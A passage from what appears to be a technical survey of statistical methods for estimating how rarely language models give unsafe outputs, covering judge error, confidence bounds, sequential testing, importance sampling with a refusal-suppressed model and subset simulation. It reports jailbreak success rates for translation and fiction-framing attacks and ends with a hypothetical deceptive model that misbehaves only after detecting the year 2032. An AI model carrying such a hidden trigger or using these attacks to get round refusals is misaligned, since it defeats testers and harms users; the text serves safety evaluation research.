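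Checking only the flagged outputs does not find the unsafe ones that the judge missed. It also removes the false alarms that were making the bound cautious, so the time to the first confirmed unsafe output is at least T. To find misses, the tester has to read outputs that the judge passed. A random sample of these works poorly when p is small. If the judge catches half of the unsafe outputs in the example, about 1 in 20,000 of those it passes will be unsafe, and a random sample of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of containing one. Reading the passed outputs with the highest risk scores is more likely to find misses, though it will not find those the judge scored very low.

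### Using several judges

Running several judges on the stored outputs shows how much a conclusion depends on the judge, but the true value may lie outside the range of their results. The strictest judge can also differ from one attack to another. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages succeeded in 63% of cases according to the fine-tuned classifier and 3% according to the Qwen3 judge. An attack that placed the request in a science-fiction story succeeded in 0% of cases according to the classifier and 37% according to the Qwen3 judge.

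Combining judges doesn't guarantee a better answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. It concludes that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip, but that figure comes from outputs that another judge had already flagged. Such a set contains few plain refusals, which are much easier to judge, so the figure understates accuracy over all outputs. It is still a reason to be cautious about first flags, which come from the same difficult group.

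Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can even increase errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which a model checks answers to problems. 60% of the wrong answers pass a check three times in four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A single check therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because answers that usually pass a single check almost always win the vote.

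### Correcting the rate, and why this fails for rare outputs

If a tester knows f and s, they can solve the formula for q to recover p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model-based judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate f and s from a set of outputs that people have also labelled, and they widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. In simulations with a judge that was wrong 30% of the time on one class and 10% on the other, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

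The correction becomes unstable when p is smaller than f, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the judge in the worked example flags 1,100 of a million outputs, and the tester estimates f by running the judge on 10,000 outputs that people have labeled safe. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of these, the estimate of p is 1 in 10,000, which is correct. The estimate doubles if it flags 9, falls to zero if it flags 11, and is negative if it flags 12. Chance will often change the count by three or more.

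Labelling more outputs reduces the error only slowly. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues implies that bringing the standard error down to a quarter of p would require human labels for about 1.6 million safe outputs. Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling 160,000 outputs directly. If the judge misses nothing, they could reach it by reading only the roughly 176 outputs it flags among those 160,000. Lee and colleagues also derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. For a judge with no misses, the condition is roughly that p is larger than f.

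Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the judge's rate over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in a random subsample labelled by humans. They find conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise. A refined version gives the judge's labels less weight when they track the human labels poorly, which makes a badly wrong estimate less likely. But in the worked example, this version would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 9% compared with using no judge.

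A formal test of whether a model is safe enough has the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about f and s. This controls the chance of approving an unsafe model. For the judge from the example, with a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 labelled safe outputs, a model would pass only if its flagged rate were below about 0.06%. A perfectly safe model would nearly always fail, because false alarms alone would give it a flagged rate of 0.1%.

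Reusing error rates from another model requires fewer labels but adds a further risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on multiple-choice questions and reports a case where shared error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. It recommends checking s − f separately for each model, because the correction is unreliable when s − f is small. For rare outputs, the correction can fail even when s − f is large, as in the worked example, where s − f is 0.999 out of a maximum of 1.

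A tester may know only limits on the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such limits to constrain its estimate of the failure rate. A minimum value for s is enough to give a lower bound on T. False alarms can only raise q, so p is at most q / s whatever f is. If the judge catches at least 80% of unsafe outputs, a q of 0.0011 means p is at most about 0.0014. If people read the flagged outputs and confirm that 0.0001 of all outputs are both flagged and unsafe, the limit on p falls to 0.000125. Both limits treat the measured rates as exact, but a finite test only estimates them.

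## Bounding the time for one prompt from a finite test

Suppose a tester draws n outputs for one prompt and finds none of them unsafe. The estimate of p is 0/n, or zero, and the usual margin of error is also zero because its formula uses that estimate. Taken literally, these figures would mean T is infinite, which no finite test can show. Doctors face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 discussion, in which they stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. A tester can, however, work out how large p could be before a clean test, meaning one with no unsafe outputs, would be surprising.

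### The rule of three

If the draws are independent and p is fixed, all n outputs are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when p equals:

95% upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test draws n independent outputs for one prompt and all are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the probability that an output is unsafe, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were any larger, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce only safe outputs. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. After 3,000 safe outputs, the limit is just under 1 in 1,000.

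The 95% describes the method, not the particular prompt. A tester who uses the method on many prompts will set the limit below the true p in at most 5% of tests. In the test of 313 requests by Angell and colleagues, any request with no harmful output in 10,000 draws has an upper limit of 0.03%, but a tester who calculated all 313 limits should expect up to 16 of them to be too low. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/313, which raises the 0.03% limit to 0.087%.

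If the judge may miss up to 20% of unsafe outputs, the tester divides the upper limit on p by 0.8. After 3,000 outputs with none flagged, the adjusted limit is about 1 in 800.

### When some outputs were unsafe

If c of the n outputs are unsafe, the upper limit is the value of p at which a test would give c or fewer unsafe outputs only 5% of the time:

C(n, 0)(1 − p)^n + C(n, 1) p (1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) = 0.05

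The lower limit is the value of p at which a test would give c or more unsafe outputs only 5% of the time. The lower and upper limits are called the Clopper-Pearson limits. When c is zero, only the first term remains, so the upper limit is the one above. For larger c, software solves the equation.

| Unsafe outputs in 3,000 | 95% lower limit on p | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
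| 1 | 0.0017% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.066% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.56% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies these limits to repeated outputs for one prompt. It splits the permitted error equally between the two ends, so a 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side. The upper limit after a test with no harmful outputs is then about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, and a tester should state which version they used. In an example at 99% confidence, the model gave no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1 it gave four, and the limits jumped as the harmful outputs appeared.

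### How many further samples the limit covers

If p is at most L, the chance of an unsafe output in m further samples is at most 1 − (1 − L)^m. With the limit L from 3,000 safe outputs, this bound stays under 10% for only 105 further samples. So if p is within that limit, T has at least a 90% chance of exceeding 105 in a fresh run on the same prompt. A single unsafe output among the 3,000 would reduce the 105 to 66.

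When a test of any length produces only safe outputs, the tester can be 95% confident that the risk of an unsafe output stays below 10% over a further run about 3.5% as long as the test. To cover 10,000 further samples, the tester would need about 284,000 safe outputs.

### A prediction that skips p

Another argument draws conclusions about the next m samples directly from the test, without estimating p. It requires only that the outputs be exchangeable, which means the probability of a sequence of safe and unsafe labels depends on how many are unsafe and not on their order. Independent draws at a fixed p are exchangeable, and so are the replies of a service that stores its first answer and repeats it, because all the labels are the same. The outputs are not exchangeable if the company changes the model after the test, or if an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

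For any exchangeable sequence, the chance that the first n outputs are all safe and at least one of the next m is unsafe is at most m/(n + m). To prove this, suppose that c of the n + m outputs are unsafe. If c is zero, the event cannot happen. Otherwise, mark one of the unsafe outputs at random. Every order is equally likely, so the marked output is among the last m with probability m/(n + m). The first n outputs can all be safe only if the marked output is among the last m, so the event has at most this probability. The bound holds for every c, so it also holds when c is unknown.

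With n = 3,000 and a bound of 10%, m can be as large as 333. This is more than three times the 105 samples that the limit on p allows, because the two numbers are answers to different questions.

Suppose a tester examines many prompts, each with p = 1 in 1,000. About 5% of the tests are clean after 3,000 outputs. Of the prompts that pass, 28% will produce an unsafe output within the next 333 samples. So 1.4% of all tests are clean and then followed by an unsafe output within those samples, which is well within the bound. But anyone who relies on a clean result faces a 28% risk.

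The 333 figure suits a policy of testing each prompt 3,000 times and using it 333 times if the test is clean. The policy will let through an unsafe output in at most 10% of all cases, including those where the test finds one and the prompt is never used. The 105 figure suits a claim about the prompt's p. Neither figure gives the chance of an unsafe output given that this particular test was clean.

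The bound of m/(n + m) is also loose for ordinary repeated sampling. It is exact only if every group of n + m outputs contains exactly one unsafe output, and independent draws don't guarantee that. With independent draws at a fixed p, the chance that 3,000 test outputs are all safe and at least one of the next 333 is unsafe is at most 3.9%, reached when p is about 1 in 3,200.

### Stopping at the first unsafe output

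A tester who stops at the first unsafe output has a single observation, T = t. If p were much larger than 3/t, the first t − 1 outputs would probably not all have been safe. If p were much smaller than 0.05/t, an unsafe output would probably not have appeared so soon. Allowing a 5% error on each side gives a 90% interval:

lower limit = 1 − 0.95^(1/t), or about 0.05/t

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/(t − 1)), or about 3/t

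The upper limit is nearly sixty times the lower one. If the first unsafe output comes at draw 1,000, p could be anywhere from about 1 in 19,500 to 1 in 334.

The stopping rule affects the limits even when the data look the same. If the only unsafe output in 1,000 draws is the last one, the upper limit is 0.47% for a tester who fixed n at 1,000 in advance and 0.30% for one who planned to stop at the first unsafe output. The limits differ because the test with a fixed n could have ended with no unsafe outputs, while the other would have continued until it found one.

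Continuing past the first unsafe output narrows the interval quickly. If the tester waits for three unsafe outputs, the upper limit is about eight times the lower one; with ten, it is about three times. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a similar choice for aircraft control software. They wanted to tell a good system from one that fails ten times as often, while rejecting the good one only 5% of the time. By their formulas, a test that ends at the first failure would accept the bad system 60% of the time. Waiting for a second failure would reduce this to 13%, and a third to about 1%.

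### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. Suppose a prompt has p = 1%, and a tester hopes to show that p is lower. If the first 299 outputs are all safe, which has a 5% chance of happening, the upper limit falls just below 1% and the tester is misled. If an unsafe output appears first, the tester may continue. The limit also falls below 1% after 473 outputs with one unsafe, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. Any one of these sample sizes, chosen in advance, would give a wrong claim about 5% of the time. A tester who tries them in turn and stops when the limit first falls below 1% has a 12% chance of a wrong claim. If the tester is willing to continue forever, the chance approaches 100%.

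*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured this error in experiments that compared six equally good models and checked the results 200 times during each run, at a nominal error rate of 5%. Ordinary methods wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single check at a planned time, the same methods erred in under 4% of runs.

Stopping early is valid if the tester states the whole rule beforehand and calculates the error for that rule. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that claims p is below 1% only if the first 299 outputs are all safe. The tester can therefore stop at the first unsafe output. If p is 1%, the rule makes this claim falsely 5% of the time. If p is 0.5%, the claim is true, but the rule makes it only 22% of the time.

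A tester who wants to check the results at any time needs limits that hold at every sample size at once. Statisticians call such limits time-uniform or anytime-valid, and a series of them is a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as one with at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at all steps simultaneously. The limits therefore remain valid no matter why the tester stops.

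A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% error among all the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives look number j a share of 6 × 0.05/(π² × j²). These shares add up to 5% even if the tester never stops looking. Suppose the tester looks after every 1,000 outputs and has seen no unsafe output by the third look. That look's share is 0.0034, and using it in place of 0.05 in the formula for a clean test gives an upper limit of 0.19%, compared with 0.10% for a single planned look. If the tester looked after every output instead, the limit after the same 3,000 outputs would be 0.65%.

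The choice of formula matters even more for rare outputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* combines its shares with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any average of numbers between 0 and 1 but doesn't give a tighter limit when p is small. With a look after every output, its upper limit after 3,000 safe outputs is 5.8%, about nine times the exact limit with the same shares. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a Hoeffding-type formula, sampling outputs for one prompt until the limits put the rate of bad outputs above or below a target. These limits are practical for a target of 10%, but for 1 in 1,000 they would need millions of outputs.

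### The argument from software reliability

In the 1990s, engineers debated at length how much testing can prove. Butler and Finelli considered a common target for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

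Butler and Finelli's formula for the chance of at least one failure is the same as the one for risk at k, so their arithmetic applies here. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million safe outputs to show that p is below 1 in a million at 95% confidence, and 3 billion for 1 in a billion. They allowed that the test may be short enough if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run it much faster. In one of their examples, a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. A prompt that users send a few times a day may be a similar case, since a tester can draw thousands of outputs for it in parallel.

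In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should change a tester's mind. If a tester starts out thinking that failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely, then after 520 independent trials with no harm, the tester should still give the higher rate a 44% chance. Making the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one would take about 4,600 clean trials. If the higher rate were below about 1 in 72,000 and the lower rate were half of it, even 100,000 clean trials could not make the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one.

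Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli using a Bayesian method. They started with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updated it with the results. With a prior meant to express ignorance, they found that a system that has run for t0 hours without failing has a probability of t0/(t0 + t) of surviving another t hours. The system therefore has an even chance of surviving for as long again as the test lasted, so a tester with no other evidence would need a billion hours of testing without a failure to claim an even chance of surviving another billion.

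For repeated outputs, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m outputs is unsafe after n safe ones. After 3,000 safe outputs, the chance is 10% for the next 333. This nearly matches the bound for exchangeable outputs but, unlike that bound, it is the chance given that this test was clean. It also depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict when no event has occurred. For example, the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, halves the chance to about 5%.

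Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this but pointed out that other doubts then become more important, including whether the method of deciding if an output is correct (for language models, the judge) can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to engineers who cited them for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what testing can show. They had argued only that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

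### What earlier evidence can add

The main reply to the pessimists is that a test is rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also know how a team designed the system, or how similar ones have performed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to use such knowledge. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 90% probability that the system has no faults, and then uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs.

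Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a prompt can never produce an unsafe output, has no view about p otherwise, and then draws 3,000 safe outputs. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a p of about 1 in 4,200, which is low enough for the prompt to pass the test fairly often and high enough for it to produce an unsafe output later. Under this prior, the chance of an unsafe output in the next 3,000 samples is 2.6%, so the chance is at most 2.6% for any prior consistent with the tester's belief. A prior that treats all values of p as equally likely would give 50%.

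A tester can also bound the risk for one stage of use at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions in service. At first, regulators need only enough confidence to cover six months of flights by a small fleet, and the experience from those months then supports the next six. In the prompt example, the worst-case risk over the next 300 samples is only 0.4%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have developed the same idea into staged deployment plans for self-driving cars.

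The objection is that the result then depends more on the prior than on the test. If the tester in the example were only 50% sure that the prompt was safe, the same 3,000 outputs would leave a worst-case risk of 17% over the next 3,000, instead of 2.6%. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who wants a system to have an even chance of surviving a million hours after a thousand hours of testing. Under one prior that gives this result, the engineer already believed the chance was 46% before the test.

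In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a long series of test runs without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system if the assessor doubts whether the runs are independent, because it also makes it more plausible that the runs merely repeat one another.

A 90% belief that a prompt is perfectly safe is also hard to justify. Since p is rarely exactly zero at temperatures above zero, the tester would have to believe that p is too small to matter for as long as the prompt is in use. Tests of an earlier version of the model could support that belief if p has not risen since. The self-driving car research makes a similar assumption when it carries evidence across a software change. But an update that makes a model safer on average can still raise p for a particular prompt.

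## Estimating probabilities too small to count

After 10,000 safe outputs for one prompt, a tester can be fairly confident that p is below 0.03%. It could still be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 billion, and the mean of T would be 5,000 draws in the first case and 5 billion in the second. To tell such cases apart by counting, the tester has to see unsafe outputs, and enough of them to limit the effect of chance. With n independent draws, the standard error of the estimate as a share of p is:

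relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p)), or about 1 / √(n × p)

If each draw is unsafe with a small probability p, n draws produce n × p unsafe outputs on average, and the relative standard error of the estimate of p is about 1/√(np). A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 unsafe outputs, or 100/p draws. If p is 1 in 10,000, that means a million draws for one prompt and 313 million for a benchmark of 313 requests. With only 10,000 draws per prompt, the relative standard error is about 100%.

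### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing from a second model that produces unsafe outputs more often than the target, the model under test. The tester then corrects for the difference:

1. Draw k outputs for the prompt from the second model and have the judge label each one.
2. For each unsafe output x, calculate the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the target writes exactly this text and Q(x) is the probability that the second model does.
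3. Add up the weights of the unsafe outputs and divide by k.

If the second model writes a text 1,000 times as often as the target, each appearance counts for only 1/1,000. The estimate therefore averages p over many tests.

As an invented example, suppose the target has only three possible replies to a prompt: it refuses, it gives a warning and then helps, or it helps immediately. The last two are unsafe, and their combined probability, p, is 0.0001.

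| Reply | Probability under the target | Probability under the second model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | not needed |
| Warning, then help | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Immediate help | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Ten draws from the second model might give six refusals and two of each unsafe reply. The weights of the four unsafe replies add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 10 draws gives the correct probability, 0.0001. Ten draws will often give a different mixture, but about 240 are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, which would take a million draws from the target.

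Real replies are harder to handle because they can take countless forms and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the models multiply. If the target model assigns each token in a 200-token reply 1.05 times the probability that the second model does, the reply's weight is over 17,000.

### Choosing the second model

The ideal second model would produce only unsafe outputs, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this model in practice, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by adjusting the target's internal activity while it writes, so that it refuses less often. This requires no retraining, and they can vary the strength of the adjustment.

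Two further settings keep the adjusted model close to the target. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each next token. The other lets the adjusted model write the beginning of a reply and the target write the rest. The rest is sampled with the target's own probabilities, so it doesn't affect the weight.

To select the settings, Angell and colleagues draw outputs under many random combinations and keep the harmful ones. They then choose the combination that gives these outputs the highest probability, with more weight on outputs the target is more likely to produce. They do this with 10% of the requests and use the chosen combination for every request, so it may suit some poorly.

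The most unsafe model is not necessarily the best one to sample from. Angell and colleagues found that a stronger adjustment produced more harmful outputs but made them less like the target model's, which increased the variance of the estimates. When they compared estimates from 500 draws with direct counts, the selected settings gave the smallest error for every target model.

### Comparison with direct counts

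Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 requests from their 10,000-sample experiment. They drew 1,000 outputs per request from the second model, and most of the estimates were close to the direct counts. They claim the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate a p of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also estimated how often two models gave sycophantic answers, which agree with the user too readily, and how often the models made up facts. With 20 questions for each behaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

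The main comparison leaves out every request with no harmful outputs among its 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, this removes 257 of the 313 requests, including most of those with a very small p. The direct counts are also a poor standard for judging estimates near 1 in 10,000, because every request in the comparison has a direct estimate of at least 1 in 10,000, even if its p is much lower. If p were 1 in 100,000, about one in ten such requests would be included, with direct estimates at least ten times too high. Agreement in this range can show only that an estimate is roughly the right size.

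Some published estimates are too small to check by counting. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which implies a mean T of 200 billion draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, although a reworded version had an estimated p of 14%. An estimate of zero gives little information about T, because the model may have produced no harmful output in that test.

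In another check, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and, for each, the rewording with the highest estimated risk. They then drew 100 outputs directly from the target model for every request and rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings. This confirms that many of the high estimates reflected real risks, but it cannot show whether the low estimates were too low.

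### When the second model misses a kind of unsafe output

Importance sampling is unbiased if the second model can produce every unsafe output that the target can, but in a finite test the second model also has to produce those outputs often enough for them to appear. If the adjustment that suppresses refusals also suppresses warnings, the second model in the example might help immediately in 39.99% of draws and warn before helping in only 0.01%. The weight of immediate help would then fall to 0.00005, and the weight of a reply with a warning would rise to 0.8.

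In about 95% of tests with 500 draws, the warned reply never appears. The estimate is then about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true p, so the tester concludes that the mean of T is 50,000 draws when it is 10,000. In nearly all the other tests, the warned reply appears once and the estimate is 16 times p. These rare overestimates raise the average estimate to p, but a tester who runs the test only once will probably underestimate p.

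The wrong estimate also looks precise. About 200 of the 500 draws are unsafe and all have the same weight, so the usual formula gives a relative standard error of about 5%. The true relative standard error is about 360%, and reducing it to 10% would take 640,000 draws.

A tester can look for this problem in several ways:

- **Uneven weights.** If one or two draws supply most of the total, the estimate is unreliable. This exposes the overestimates in the example, where a single draw supplies 99% of the total, but it misses the far more common underestimates.
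- **The average weight of all draws, including safe ones.** This should be close to 1. A large gap shows that the models differ too much, but the missing reply in the example would change the expected average by only 0.00008.
- **Direct draws from the target.** If the target produces an unsafe output, the tester can calculate its weight. A weight of 0.8, when the other unsafe outputs have weights of 0.00005, reveals the gap immediately.
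- **A different second model.** Angell and colleagues mention prompting and further training as other ways to obtain one. If two second models give very different estimates, at least one of them is probably missing something.

The last two checks are the most useful for detecting an underestimate, because they can reveal outputs that the original second model did not produce. They can also fail, since direct draws may contain no unsafe output and two second models may fail to produce the same outputs.

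Mixing in the target gives some protection, but how much depends on how the tester mixes. Angell and colleagues mix the models at each token. With an equal mixture, one token's weight can't exceed 2, but a 100-token reply's weight could in principle reach 2^100. If the tester instead draws half of the complete replies from each model and calculates the weights for the combined sample, no reply's weight can exceed 2. The test then needs at most about twice as many draws as direct counting to reach the same relative standard error. Even so, a 500-draw test in the example would miss the warned reply about 96% of the time.

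Judge errors also distort the estimate more here than in a direct count. In the example, a refusal has a weight of about 1.7, so wrongly flagging one refusal among 500 draws adds 0.0033 to the estimate, which is 33 times the true p. A person should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

### A test in which importance sampling did worse

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, compared importance sampling with another way of using a less safe model. They started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 draws. They then measured how well each method separated the requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 draws from those with none.

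One method blends the original model with a version that rarely refuses, then measures how often the blend complies at several proportions, using only blends that comply less than half the time. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises, so extending the line to a share of 100% gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate. This method separated the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many draws, and it beat importance sampling.

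The result shows that a less safe version of a model can be a poor second model. It does not refute the method of Angell and colleagues, because Pernice and Aranguri drew from the altered model without mixing, switching or selecting the settings. Their measure also depends only on how a method ranks the requests. If every estimate of p were ten times too low, the ranking would not change, but the implied values of T would be ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail in other settings.

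### Token probabilities and what to do without them

To compute the weight P(x)/Q(x), the tester needs the target's probability for each token of a text that the target may not have written, at the temperature and other decoding settings used for the test. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, but a commercial service may not return them. Angell and colleagues also need the target's parameters to create their second model.

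*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study one fixed prompt without the target's token probabilities. The method cuts a complete response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version under a rule that favours the rare trait. Repeating this many times gives a sample in which rare responses are far more common than usual. Reweighting the sample then recovers the original probabilities. The model itself writes every new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation. A commercial service would still have to let the tester supply the beginning of a response.

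Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They gave the model the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and estimated how often it would continue with very hard-to-read text. They compared the method with 4.2 million direct samples, using about the same number of generated tokens for each. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, and gave much narrower intervals for the rarest outcomes.

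Successive versions in such a run resemble one another, so the number of versions overstates the amount of evidence. Dorman and colleagues checked whether separate runs agreed and discarded results that failed this check. They calculated the intervals by resampling complete runs instead of single responses. They also compared results from the first half of each run with those from the full run. For some of the rarest outcomes, the estimate changed by nearly its own size, so they consider those estimates reliable only to the order of magnitude.

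Harmful outputs would be harder to study this way. A readability score changes gradually, so the method can move towards difficult text in small steps. A judge of harmfulness, however, may score every refusal zero, even if one is much closer to compliance than another. Dorman and colleagues note that rare traits of this kind need a substitute score that changes smoothly and tracks the trait well.

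### Splitting a rare event into steps

Subset simulation, a method from engineering, estimates a small probability by multiplying larger ones. If 1 in 10 outputs passes a first level of severity, and 1 in 10 of those passes a second, then 1 in 100 passes both. A third such level brings the probability to 1 in 1,000, but each step only requires estimating a probability of 1 in 10.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output. The method needs only the text of the model's responses. For output length, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest outputs. They then made small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the output still passed the current length threshold. After 900 new outputs,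 they had another set of 1,000 and again kept the top 100.

In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort. A tenth of the first prompts led to outputs of at least 492 tokens. The next two levels, each passed by a tenth of the remaining set, were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the final set, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore:

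0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300

The estimate took 3,700 outputs. If the prompts in each set were independent, its relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct counting would need about 140,000 outputs to reach the same error. But many of the later prompts are altered copies of the same earlier ones, so the true error is probably larger and the reduction in outputs smaller.

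Eshra and colleagues also compared the method with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

The estimates average over prompts, so they do not give T for a fixed prompt. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open-weight models, which makes T either 1 or infinite for each prompt. For these models, a probability of 1 in 1,000 means that about one prompt in 1,000 triggers the behaviour, not that one prompt triggers it once in 1,000 draws. They used default sampling for the two commercial models, so those estimates combine differences between prompts with differences between draws.

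The result also depends on how the tester generates prompts. Eshra and colleagues used random numbers and the vocabulary of another language model to build 40-token prompts, which may not resemble anything a user would write. Replacing that other model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers describe their results as controlled comparisons and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

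A tester could apply the same idea to one prompt by changing the outputs instead of the prompts, but this would again require a graded measure of harm. If a judge gives 99% of outputs a score of zero, the tester can't use the scores to pick out the top tenth. If most unsafe outputs come from responses that look harmless at the first level, the method may also discard those responses and give an estimate that is too low, much as importance sampling does with a poor second model.

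### Earlier work on rare outputs across inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the simpler problem of how often a random input causes a small language model to choose a particular next token under greedy decoding. The probabilities ranged from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. As in the work by Eshra and colleagues, the randomness comes from the inputs, so each probability is a share of inputs rather than a waiting time for one prompt.

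Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to the rare event. Importance sampling performed best. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and the estimate falls to zero.

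Parulekar and Liu adapted the splitting method to the model's internal values and compared it with the strongest of the extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate rare events. Their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, but the extrapolation method could do better when underestimates carried a much larger one. A tester who needs a lower bound on T may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate p, because underestimating p is the dangerous error.

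*Measuring nines of reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies very high reliability on school mathematics benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Eshra and colleagues group this paper with the work of Wu and Hilton because both study rare failures across a distribution of inputs.

In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising than those that use only its outputs. He gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of samples from a prompt with an earlier date would reveal the change. Importance sampling over inputs could find it only if the search happened to try an input that triggered this detection.

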